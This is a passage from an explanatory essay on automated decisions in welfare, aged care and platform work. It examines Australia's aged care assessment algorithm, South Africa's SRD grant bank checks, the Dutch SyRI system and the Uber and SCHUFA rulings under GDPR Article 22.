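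Individual complaints suggest such cases exist. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait despite considerable needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). In June, SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) described a man whom the system had rated a low priority before he died, and reported that the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the algorithm.

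The same month, the government announced new rules that would give people with motor neurone disease priority access, as Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports. This is one answer to Meehl's broken-leg problem. Once officials know that a formula handles a condition badly, they can write an exception for everyone who has it. But a rare combination of illnesses may never affect enough people for anyone to notice the pattern.

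### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April and reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he says the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and perhaps still doesn't.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. The inquiry recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them plainly and give people a way to challenge the results, and that a body be made responsible for checking such decisions. Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

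A department official had written in an email of 19 October 2025 that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be accurate. Regression equations are easy to inspect, unlike the millions of internal numbers in an AI weather model, but applicants can't inspect equations that the department hasn't published. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed the release but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

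The report also criticised the checks on assessors. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* says that the department neither enforced the quality controls in its contracts nor confirmed that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. These failures matter more when nobody may override the result, because mistakes in the answers directly affect someone's funding.

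Anderson's findings concern the law, the explanations and the department's supervision. His investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so he did not establish how often people received a wrong result. He recommended an independent clinical evaluation.

### Testing the department's defence

The department's main argument is that a common formula treats people alike. The formula does give two applicants with identical answers the same level, whichever assessor they meet, and clinicians deciding alone often can't be that consistent. Research on clinicians and judges also gives reason to doubt that unrestricted overrides would be better.

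That research, though, covers formulas tested against later events, such as new arrests. The department hasn't shown that its levels match what applicants need, so the results could be consistently too low. Consistency also depends on assessors recording similar people in similar ways, which is harder to assume if some lack the required qualifications.

In the second argument, the department says that funding is limited and that a standard method allocates it fairly. Overrides could be expensive, because an assessor who has just met a struggling applicant probably feels more pressure to raise a level than to lower it. According to Swerissen, one level can be worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. If assessors moved 5% of 200,000 applicants up a level, the extra cost would be between A$53 million and A$200 million a year.

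Even with a limited budget, the government could allow overrides by setting aside money for them and auditing the assessors who use them most. A shortage of money doesn't fully explain how little care people received in the programme's first year. The MP Rebekha Sharkie said that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers for expanding more slowly than expected. If he is right, raising people's levels might have given many of them a larger budget but no provider to supply the extra care. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help.

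The department also points to the 22,000 assessments from 2023 and to more than 200,000 in 2024–25, which it used to change the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the algorithm never had a trial before its rollout. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 trial tested questions and collected answers to build a formula from. It didn't test whether the finished formula, used alone, gave people the right amount of support.

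The trial data also had gaps. Taylor Fry found that assessors had used two incontinence scales and a depression scale in fewer than 3% of cases each, or at most about 660 people, which it thought was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. Despite its large sample, the trial therefore collected little data on some of the people whose needs are hardest to judge.

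The 2024–25 assessments could be more useful than the department's reply suggests. Assessors could still override the tool that year, so the records should show how often they disagreed with it, in which direction and for whom. An evaluator could give a sample of those cases to independent clinicians who see neither the computed level nor the assessor's choice. If the clinicians mostly agreed with the tool's results, the department would have a good argument for restricting overrides. If they agreed with the assessors about dementia but not about mobility, the Rules could allow overrides for dementia and forbid them for mobility.

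Later outcomes would be harder to interpret. An applicant with too little funding might end up in hospital, which would suggest her level was wrong. But one with enough funding might stay well because of the help it paid for. As with defendants in jail, the decision affects the outcome evaluators would use to judge it.

### Is it another Robodebt?

On 9 February 2026, the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has made the same comparison. After the Ombudsman's report, the shadow health minister, Anne Ruston, said the government had ignored the lessons of Robodebt.

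Under both systems, people have had to challenge a number without a full explanation of where it came from, and ministers made the essential choice while preparing a budget. But Robodebt had no legal basis, while the aged care algorithm has an explicit one. A court that rejected Robodebt's averages for lack of legal authority would probably tell a delegate to apply the aged care Rules as written, even if she thought the result absurd. Robodebt's arithmetic was also demonstrably wrong for anyone with an uneven income, whereas the aged care algorithm's accuracy is unknown.

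Restoring overrides therefore requires changing the law or the Rules. Ruston introduced a bill to do so in June 2026. According to HelloCare (2026), it would let assessors vary a result they judge inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. The Senate passed the bill, although Labor, the governing party, opposed it. Rae then promised a separate form of human oversight, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). In August, Aged Care Insite reported that Labor had moved to shut down debate on the bill.

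On 16 October the government announced its alternative, which it expects to start in January 2027. An assessor will be able to refer an exceptional case to the department for review. The Ombudsman had asked for more than this. The proposals differ mainly in who may change a level:

| Route | Who may change the level | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal review | The department | The applicant asks within 28 days | In force |
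| Referral by assessors | The department | Exceptional circumstances | Due in January 2027 |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests | The department has "noted" it |
| Ruston's bill | The assessor | Clinical judgment indicates that the result is inaccurate | Passed the Senate, stalled in the lower house |

The referral route lets the department keep control over exceptions and hold them to a consistent standard, but the applicant has to wait while another official considers a case the assessor has already examined. Its effect will depend on how strictly the department defines "exceptional" and how many cases its staff can consider. Anderson doubted that the route would be enough.

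In late November, a Senate committee's interim report supported a full override. Its 19 recommendations included an immediate change in the law to let humans intervene at the point of assessment. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. An independent review of the classification and priority algorithms should reach parliament in the first half of 2027. Parliament could therefore decide on overrides before it has evidence on whether the algorithm or the assessors are more accurate.

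Porter's theory fits the dispute fairly well. A uniform formula protected the department from accusations of arbitrary treatment until people began complaining about the formula's results. But the formula was still binding a year after the programme began, despite objections from the Ombudsman, a Senate majority and some members of the government's own advisory panel. These objections have led to promises of review and more published information, but the government's control of the lower house has kept the rule in place.

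### Disability support

The same question now arises in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after someone assesses a participant's needs. Critics call this "robo-planning".

The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026, a government bill to reform the scheme, also covers automated decisions. According to CareVision's *Senate Inquiry into NDIS Reform Bill Extended Following Proposed Amendments*, the government was asked in an interim report to clarify how such decisions would work, and proposed amendments would make them more transparent. Ability News reports that a committee recommended passing the bill but split sharply by party. The Greens wanted it withdrawn, and the Coalition,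 to which Ruston belongs, considered it underdeveloped.

On 17 August, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) nevertheless reported that the bill was expected to pass that week with the Coalition's support. The bill largely kept the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. As with Robodebt and home care, the government is making decisions about automation alongside decisions about spending. More transparency would help a participant see why her computed budget is too small, but a planner could correct it only if the rules also allowed planners to depart from it.

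## South African grants and Dutch fraud detection: control over linked data

Polish counsellors and Australian assessors questioned people and typed in the answers, so they had some control over the software's input. Other systems need no interview because they use data linking, which combines records already held by bodies such as tax offices and banks so that an agency can draw conclusions about a person. Scholars such as Cohen trace algorithms' authority partly to control over such records. If they are right, a court should be able to end a system's authority by cutting off its access to records, however well it performs. Courts in South Africa and the Netherlands have both ruled against linking systems, with very different results so far.

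### A grant that depends on bank records

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic had put many people out of work. The grant originally paid R350 a month and now pays R370 (about US$23) to adults under 60 who have no income and no other grant. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants against state databases. According to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, the things that counted against applicants included a government salary, student aid, imprisonment, tax payments and an employer's contributions to unemployment insurance.

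In August 2020 SASSA also began checking applicants' bank accounts. The rule that recipients must have no income stayed the same, but the agency declined about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant. This is the best available evidence of the effect of a new data link alone, though some of those people had probably gone back to work as the lockdown eased. The agency soon agreed to reconsider the check.

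In April 2022 the Department of Social Development's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress* (2022) gave bank records much more weight. If the bank result contradicted the databases, the bank result decided the case. The regulations also made people apply online and set an income limit of R350 a month, down from the R595 that had applied on appeal. By applying, people consented to SASSA exchanging their information with banks, the Department of Home Affairs and any other institution it considered necessary. Applicants SASSA refused could appeal online but couldn't submit new evidence. The bank record therefore had formal authority, and applicants had almost no way to correct a wrong conclusion drawn from it.

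SASSA also needed the banks to cooperate. The minister said the agency had to buy banking services before it could run the monthly test, according to GroundUp's *About 7.5 million people receive the R350 grant*. Her department had said earlier that the finance minister approved the contract in April, but the banks' lawyers were still working through it. The Institute for Economic Justice's *National scandal unfolds as it is revealed that government has failed* claims that the government paid no SRD grants in April or May 2022, although officials also blamed badly drafted transitional rules. A missing contract could delay payments to millions of people regardless of how good the software was.

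### How a loan becomes income

Suppose an unemployed man borrows R700 from his sister to travel to job interviews. The bank check shows R700 paid into his account, which is above the current income limit of R624 a month, so SASSA refuses him that month's R370 grant, although he has earned nothing. SASSA would also refuse him if the R700 were a gift for his child's school shoes, or if a neighbour without a bank account had asked him to receive her wages.

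The regulations also apply the R624 threshold to each account separately. Someone who receives R400 in each of two accounts passes, while the man with R700 in one account fails. As with Robodebt, the figure in the record is correct, but the agency draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### How many people lost the grant, and why

The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that 16 million people benefited from the grant at first and that the number had fallen to 5.6 million by 2022. Twala (2025), the judge in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, also writes that more than 16 million people benefited in the early stages. But his monthly figures show that approvals fell by about half, from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, rather than by the two-thirds that Gaffley's figures imply. Since 15.8 million people had applied in March, the 16 million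 may be a count of applicants, or of everyone who had ever received the grant.

The June figures in the table come from SAnews' *Social Development proposes amendment to R350 SRD grant regulations* (2022) and the others from Twala.

| Month | Income limit | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | R595, on appeal only | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | R350 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
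| June 2022 | R350 | 11.4 million | 5.2 million | 46% |
| March 2023 | R624 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

On these figures, the whole of April's fall came from fewer applications. Everyone had to reapply under the new rules, and applications opened only about a week before the end of the month (Damons 2022, *Seven million people have applied for the R350 grant since Saturday*). GroundUp's *R350-a-month grant extended until March 2024* gives SASSA's lower count of April approvals, just under 4.8 million. That matches 8.1 million applications minus the 3.3 million refusals in the parliamentary reply. Even on that count, fewer applications explain most of the fall.

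By June more people had applied, but the agency was refusing a larger share of them. If it had still approved 69% of applicants, 7.9 million people would have qualified. Approvals fell by 5.7 million between March and June. Fewer applications than in March account for about 3.0 million of that drop, and more frequent refusals for about 2.7 million.

Neither number measures the effect of automation alone. Some people may have stayed away because they couldn't apply online, and others because they knew that the lower limit excluded them. Refusals could also have risen because of the lower limit as well as the bank check. In August 2022, after the civil society organisation Black Sash went to court, the minister raised the limit to R624 and removed the clause that made the bank result final. The automated bank check continued, yet by March 2023 approvals had recovered to 8.3 million. Much of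 the fall in 2022 therefore probably came from the R350 limit and the disruption of reapplying, and less from the software itself.

A shortage of money doesn't directly explain the size of the fall either. The department had budgeted for 10.5 million people, twice as many as SASSA approved in June. The Auditor-General found that the agency underspent by R4 billion in 2022/23 because of low uptake under the new means test, according to allAfrica's *Members of Parliament criticise the agency for R316-million in overpayments*.

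But low uptake affected later budgets. The original allocation was about R44 billion, enough to pay 10.5 million people R350 a month for a year. The Treasury reduced it to R36 billion for 2023/24 and R33.6 billion for 2024/25, enough for 8 million people. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* reports that in October 2026 the Treasury cut the current year's allocation because fewer people than expected had taken up the grant. If the checks wrongly refuse people, the grant appears to need less money than it should, and the smaller budget gives officials a reason to keep the checks.

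### The High Court ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices as well as online, and struck down the clauses that allowed checks against databases and bank accounts. He also rejected the ban on new evidence in appeals, the R624 limit and the R370 payment. He gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising both amounts.

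Twala defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, a business or investments. Financial support, which can also disqualify an applicant, means regular payments that the person has a legal right to receive, so a loan from a sister is neither income nor financial support.

Both sides accepted that the state databases were unreliable because agencies didn't update them often enough. The litigants cited a 2021 report by a university research unit and a Treasury team, which estimated that old employment data led to the rejection of 35% of eligible people, about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this rate from the age of the data and how often people change jobs, rather than by counting actual mistakes. Still, the Treasury had reason to doubt the databases before the 2022 rules. The government argued that applicants should keep their records up to date.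 Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government.

In the judgment, Twala criticised the rule that bank results take precedence over the databases, but the minister had deleted that clause more than two years earlier. Twala may have relied on the old text, or SASSA may have kept treating bank results as decisive without a rule requiring it. If SASSA did, the bank check kept its authority in practice after losing part of its formal authority.

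Twala concluded that officials persisted with the checks to reduce the number of recipients. The evidence about their motives is mixed. The Institute for Economic Justice wrote in 2022 that the minister had blamed the tighter criteria on a lack of Treasury funding, but the institute criticized the rules and later became a party to the case. In July 2022, the department said publicly that it was worried about the low approvals and proposed a higher limit.

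### The government's defence and the appeal

The Treasury argued in the High Court that no other method could prove a person's means as reliably as the bank test, and that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and waste. It said that excluding gifts and loans from income would raise the grant's cost by as much as R60 billion a year. At R370 a month, that would pay for another 13.5 million people. Adding the 8.5 million who already receive the grant gives 22 million, more than the 18.3 million the government estimated to be eligible. R60 billion is therefore probably an upper limit, but even half of it would nearly double the grant's budget.

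Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury now puts the cost of the changes at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the payment and the income limit rise. Most of the dispute over that figure concerns how generous the grant should be, not whether the checks work.

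Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, defended automation itself. He said that about 15 million people were on the system and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". This is a claim about capability, but it concerns scale rather than accuracy. The software can check every applicant's bank account every month, which a staff of officials could hardly do.

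The argument is weaker as a defence of online-only applications. An official can help someone without a phone fill in the form, and the software can still do the checking. SASSA already accepts applications in person for its other grants. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why its offices couldn't help people who can't afford a cellphone, and the Treasury's lawyer pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

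Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. The government had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow, yet the Department of Social Development's regulations as amended in April 2025 still barred new evidence. The litigants say that 99% of appeals fail, according to Roberts (2026). This figure is much weaker evidence than it would normally be that most of the original decisions were right, because a tribunal that sees only the original information will tend to repeat the original result.

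The appeal judges had not ruled by late November 2026. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, SASSA still checks bank accounts every month, about 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has extended it to March 2028. The government is also waiting for the judgment before deciding on a permanent replacement.

### SyRI and the Dutch courts

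The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) flagged people for suspected fraud but made no decisions about them. Social affairs officials devised it in 2014 to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). A government decree allowed it to use 17 categories of records, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and whether someone had health insurance.

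A municipality and agencies such as the tax office asked the minister to run a project, often in a particular neighbourhood. A data bureau replaced people's names with codes, joined the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of those who matched, and government analysts reviewed their cases before the agencies received risk reports.

Suppose a woman claims benefits as someone who lives alone, but housing records show a second adult at her address. She may be hiding a partner, or her son may have moved out without updating his registration. Investigators could visit her to find out, but SyRI's risk report couldn't stop her benefits. SyRI was therefore decision support, whereas SASSA's check can refuse a grant without an official considering the case. SyRI could still have strongly influenced whom investigators visited.

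Civil rights groups and other claimants sued the government, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Article 8 allows a state to intrude on private life for purposes such as preventing fraud if it strikes a fair balance. The court accepted the purpose but found the law too opaque. The government hadn't disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and it didn't tell people that it had processed their records, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model was discriminating against residents of the poor neighbourhoods where authorities used it.

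The judges had no way to test SyRI's accuracy, and their ruling didn't depend on it. They also didn't forbid agencies from linking records. They might have upheld a law that gave people more information and stronger safeguards.

### What Dutch authorities did afterwards

The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. Ministers had little to lose by giving it up, since the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new cases of fraud.

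Other systems continued because the court had ruled only on the SyRI legislation. Rotterdam, one of the cities that had tried SyRI, also had its own machine-learning model, which used city data to rank welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports and Wired reported in 2023 that the model used 315 pieces of information per person. They also reported that the city suspended it in 2021, about a year after SyRI ended, following criticism from the local audit office.

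Parliament also passed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which the Senate approved in 2024. It lets four named partnerships, including some that fight organised crime and money laundering, pool and analyse records. Critics called it "Super SyRI", which is partly unfair because the partnerships that ran SyRI's welfare projects are not among the four, and the act itself sets out who may share data and for what purpose. But it gives a firmer legal basis to the wider practice of joining government records to find suspicious people.

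### How long a limit on data lasts

The Hague court ended SyRI's authority without finding that it had flagged anyone wrongly, which supports the view that whoever controls the records can control the decisions. How long such a ruling lasts seems to depend on what the government would lose by obeying it. Dutch ministers gave up a system that had found hardly any fraud, and Poland's government let profiling lapse after a ruling on data, when auditors had already called the profiling ineffective. South Africa's government expects to pay tens of billions of rand more each year without its checks, and it has resisted the ruling for almost two years. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that the government has asked the appeal judges to suspend any finding of invalidity for at least 12 months. That would give the department time to write new rules, as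 the Polish tribunal's delay did for parliament.

The government is meanwhile preparing a platform called MzansiXchange, which will let it compare grant recipients with other public records to find duplicate and fraudulent claims. Twala struck down checks for signs of income, so a search for duplicate identities might continue even if his ruling stands. Agencies could then build further checks on the same platform, although any that measured income would face the same legal objection.

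Removing data doesn't necessarily return a decision to a person, either. When the department amended the regulations in April 2025, it kept the bank and database checks that Twala had rejected and deleted the screening questionnaire, although he had found nothing wrong with its questions. If the appeal judges uphold his order and it takes effect at once, the regulations will list only the applicant's own declaration as evidence of need. SASSA might then approve almost everyone who applies, as the Treasury fears. Most applicants would be approved instead of refused, but officials still wouldn't consider each case individually.

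Twala's definition of income could outlast his ban on particular checks, because it would apply to whatever data the agency used next. Software might satisfy it by ignoring single deposits and counting only payments that recur over several months. But a brother's monthly help with the rent would also count. To distinguish his help from a wage, the software would need data on who sent the money and why, so an agency trying to make fewer mistakes might have to look further into people's private lives. A South African court could then have to decide, as the Dutch judges did, how much intrusion fraud prevention can justify.

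## Uber drivers, credit scores and the European right to a human decision

The courts in South Africa and the Netherlands limited which records an agency could use, and European law also limits what any organisation, public or private, may decide without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €825 million under Article 22 because software had cut drivers off from their work.

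### How an app can suspend a driver

Uber's software could act alone because drivers receive their trips through Uber's app, and the trips stop when the software switches off an account. A pretrial score, by contrast, has no effect until a judge acts on it. Uber also collects passengers' ratings, records the routes and writes the rules about both, so it controls the evidence about drivers as well as the penalty.

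Suppose the company averages a driver's last 100 ratings and sets a cut-off of 4.6 stars out of five. A driver with 90 five-star ratings and 10 one-star ratings averages exactly 4.6. If the next passenger gives one star and an old five-star rating drops out of the record, the average falls to 4.56 and the software deactivates the account. The software has worked correctly without predicting anything. It has applied a cut-off that reflects the company's choice about how many unhappy passengers to tolerate.

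Unlike an average, a fraud flag can be wrong about why a driver did something. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems looked for drivers who took needless detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. But a driver who detours around a closed road can produce the same route data as one who is cheating a passenger.

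Employees can usually challenge a dismissal under labour law. Uber's drivers may not be able to, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused in January 2026 to treat all of them as employees, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on work. Data protection law covers them whatever their employment status.

### The €825 million fine

The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator received the complaint in 2020 and passed it to the AP, because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, places the conduct between 2018 and 2022. The table compares the AP's findings with Uber's answers, which come from Sterling and from Nairametrics' *Uber hit with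 $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

| Practice | The AP's finding | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Software acted alone | Usually brief, and ended in 2021 |
| Temporary deactivation for low ratings | Software acted alone | Ended in 2022 |
| Permanent deactivation for persistently low ratings | Software sometimes acted alone | Never automated |

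The French regulator CNIL, which worked with the AP throughout, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account earns nothing from Uber. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. The AP did not have to show that any driver was innocent or any rating unfair, so even a perfectly accurate fraud detector would have broken the same rule.

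Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount of the fine. It claims that it never automated permanent deactivation. However, DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports the company as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which suggests that it once did. "No longer" may be the newspaper's wording rather than Uber's. An appeal court could settle the point from internal records.

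Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. This figure covers one year and excludes drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The AP hasn't published a total either, as The Next Web notes in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, so outsiders can't judge how many people the practice harmed. The AP based the fine on Uber's size. PPC Land, a trade news site, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

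Uber has appealed, and as of October no court had issued a final decision. It is also contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million that the AP imposed after the same French complaint. PPC Land cites an analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines annulled or under challenge, so the final sum could be much lower.

If Uber's dates are right, it ended these practices several years before the fine but after the French complaint. It may have stopped because of legal pressure or for commercial reasons.

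### Article 22 step by step

To decide whether a system breaks Article 22, a regulator or court works through a series of questions:

1. Has someone's personal data led to a decision about that person?
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal effects, such as ending a contract, or affect the person in a similarly significant way? The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
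4. If so, does an exception apply? There are three. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, a law may authorise it, or the person may have given explicit consent.
5. If an exception applies, has the organisation provided safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human being intervene, give their own side of the story and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

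Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The contract exception is the obvious one for a platform, but European regulators read "necessary" narrowly. Uber might argue that it can't run a ride service without removing fraudsters quickly, but a company will struggle to show that the decision had to be automated if an employee could have checked the flag. It would also have to offer the safeguards, which help only drivers who know that software made the decision.

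A literal reading of "solely" would exempt any decision that a person signs. EU guidance, reproduced on the Leiden University law blog Zwenneblog (2022), rules out this reading. A decision is no longer solely automated if a person assesses the case and considers other factors when making the final decision, but the person's role can't be merely symbolic.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

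SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses people's records to calculate the probability that they will repay a loan. It sends this credit score to a bank, which decides whether to lend, so SCHUFA has no formal authority over any loan.

In 2018, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. As Biber (2024) recounts in *Between Humans and Machines*, SCHUFA treated its method as a trade secret and maintained that its customers made the decisions. This left her with nobody to ask, because the bank could not explain how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

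The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, people would lose the protection of Article 22 whenever companies split a decision between them. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

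The ruling makes de facto authority a legal test, so a court has to examine how the lender responds to a low score, not just who signs the refusal. In 2020, the Hague court accepted that a SyRI risk report significantly affected the person it named but, as Biber notes, left open whether Article 22 applied. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a risk report might count as a decision if investigators nearly always acted on it. The Polish job-centre profiles might also count, since counsellors changed fewer than 4% of them.

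The test has a weakness, because a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score might have refused most of them anyway for low incomes or missed payments. The judges didn't say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. To show that it used its own judgment, a bank would need to record what it would have decided without the score, which most lenders have little reason to do.

Later cases have given people more ways to find out how these decisions were made. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An agency that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh the claim. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court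 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### A looser British rule and a disputed European one

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using data, including the organisation's own "legitimate interests", which the EU's exceptions don't include. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), calls the Act more permissive but warns that Uber's process might still have been illegal under it. A company must tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the result before a human.

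The British Act thus lets software decide first, with a person available afterwards. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a test the EU left to guidance and courts. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a government could widen or narrow the rule without a new Act.

The EU's platform work directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter than Article 22. Only a human may restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account, whether or not the worker is an employee. The directive has no exception for brief suspensions, so it would forbid Uber's automated suspensions, which the company defends as usually short. Platforms must also have enough people overseeing their systems, with the competence and authority to override a result, and must protect them from punishment for doing so. Polish counsellors, who feared trouble with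 supervisors if they changed a profile, had no such protection.

A directive takes effect through national laws. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reported in August that member states were still writing those laws. The deadline passed on 2 December 2026, and drivers in countries that missed it will mostly have to keep relying on the GDPR.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the contract exception, a company could use software alone even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land thinks the Uber case would have looked different under such a law, and it probably would have, because Uber would no longer have been held to the narrow reading of "necessary".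 But Uber would still have needed to inform drivers and let them contest the result.

| Rule | When software may decide alone | What the person can demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Contract, law or explicit consent | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | In force |
| UK Act of 2025 | Most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force |
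| EU platform work directive | Never, for suspending or ending an account | Written reasons, and a reply within two weeks to a request for review | National laws due since 2 December |
| Digital Omnibus | As under Article 22, but with a wider contract exception | As under Article 22 | Proposed by the Commission; needs approval from Parliament and member states |

### Two reviewers in Kraków

All these rules rest on the assumption that a person's involvement makes a difference. Before the AP's case against Uber, a group of cases tested that assumption. They were brought by drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud after a review by its staff. The AP's case didn't test it, because the AP found that no person was involved.

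In February 2021 the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. Uber hadn't appeared in court, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Uber's complaint that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". In a separate case the next month, Uber did appear and told the court that software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team investigated, and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that the court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention". But the drivers hadn't contested the description, as EU Law Analysis (2021) points out, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, so the court accepted Uber's account of the review without examining it.

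The drivers did contest it on appeal. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal distinguished between four drivers in April 2023. Uber's protocols told the two employees to analyse facts beyond the software's output. But for three of the drivers, Uber couldn't explain how the employees had influenced the decision, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the driver. Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications the reviewers in Kraków had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The judges found no proof that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated these three decisions as solely automated. The fourth driver had been given a personal interview before his removal, and the judges thought it plausible that a person had really decided his case.

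Uber replied that it did have meaningful human review and that the rulings concerned a few drivers in specific circumstances between 2018 and 2020. Uber's reply is partly fair. The court found that Uber hadn't proved its reviewers exercised judgment in these cases, but it didn't find that they never did.

A court can reasonably look for an interview, because the driver can supply facts that the software doesn't have. But an interview is only indirect evidence that a human made the decision, since the interviewer can listen and still confirm the software's flag. Uber removed the fourth driver too.

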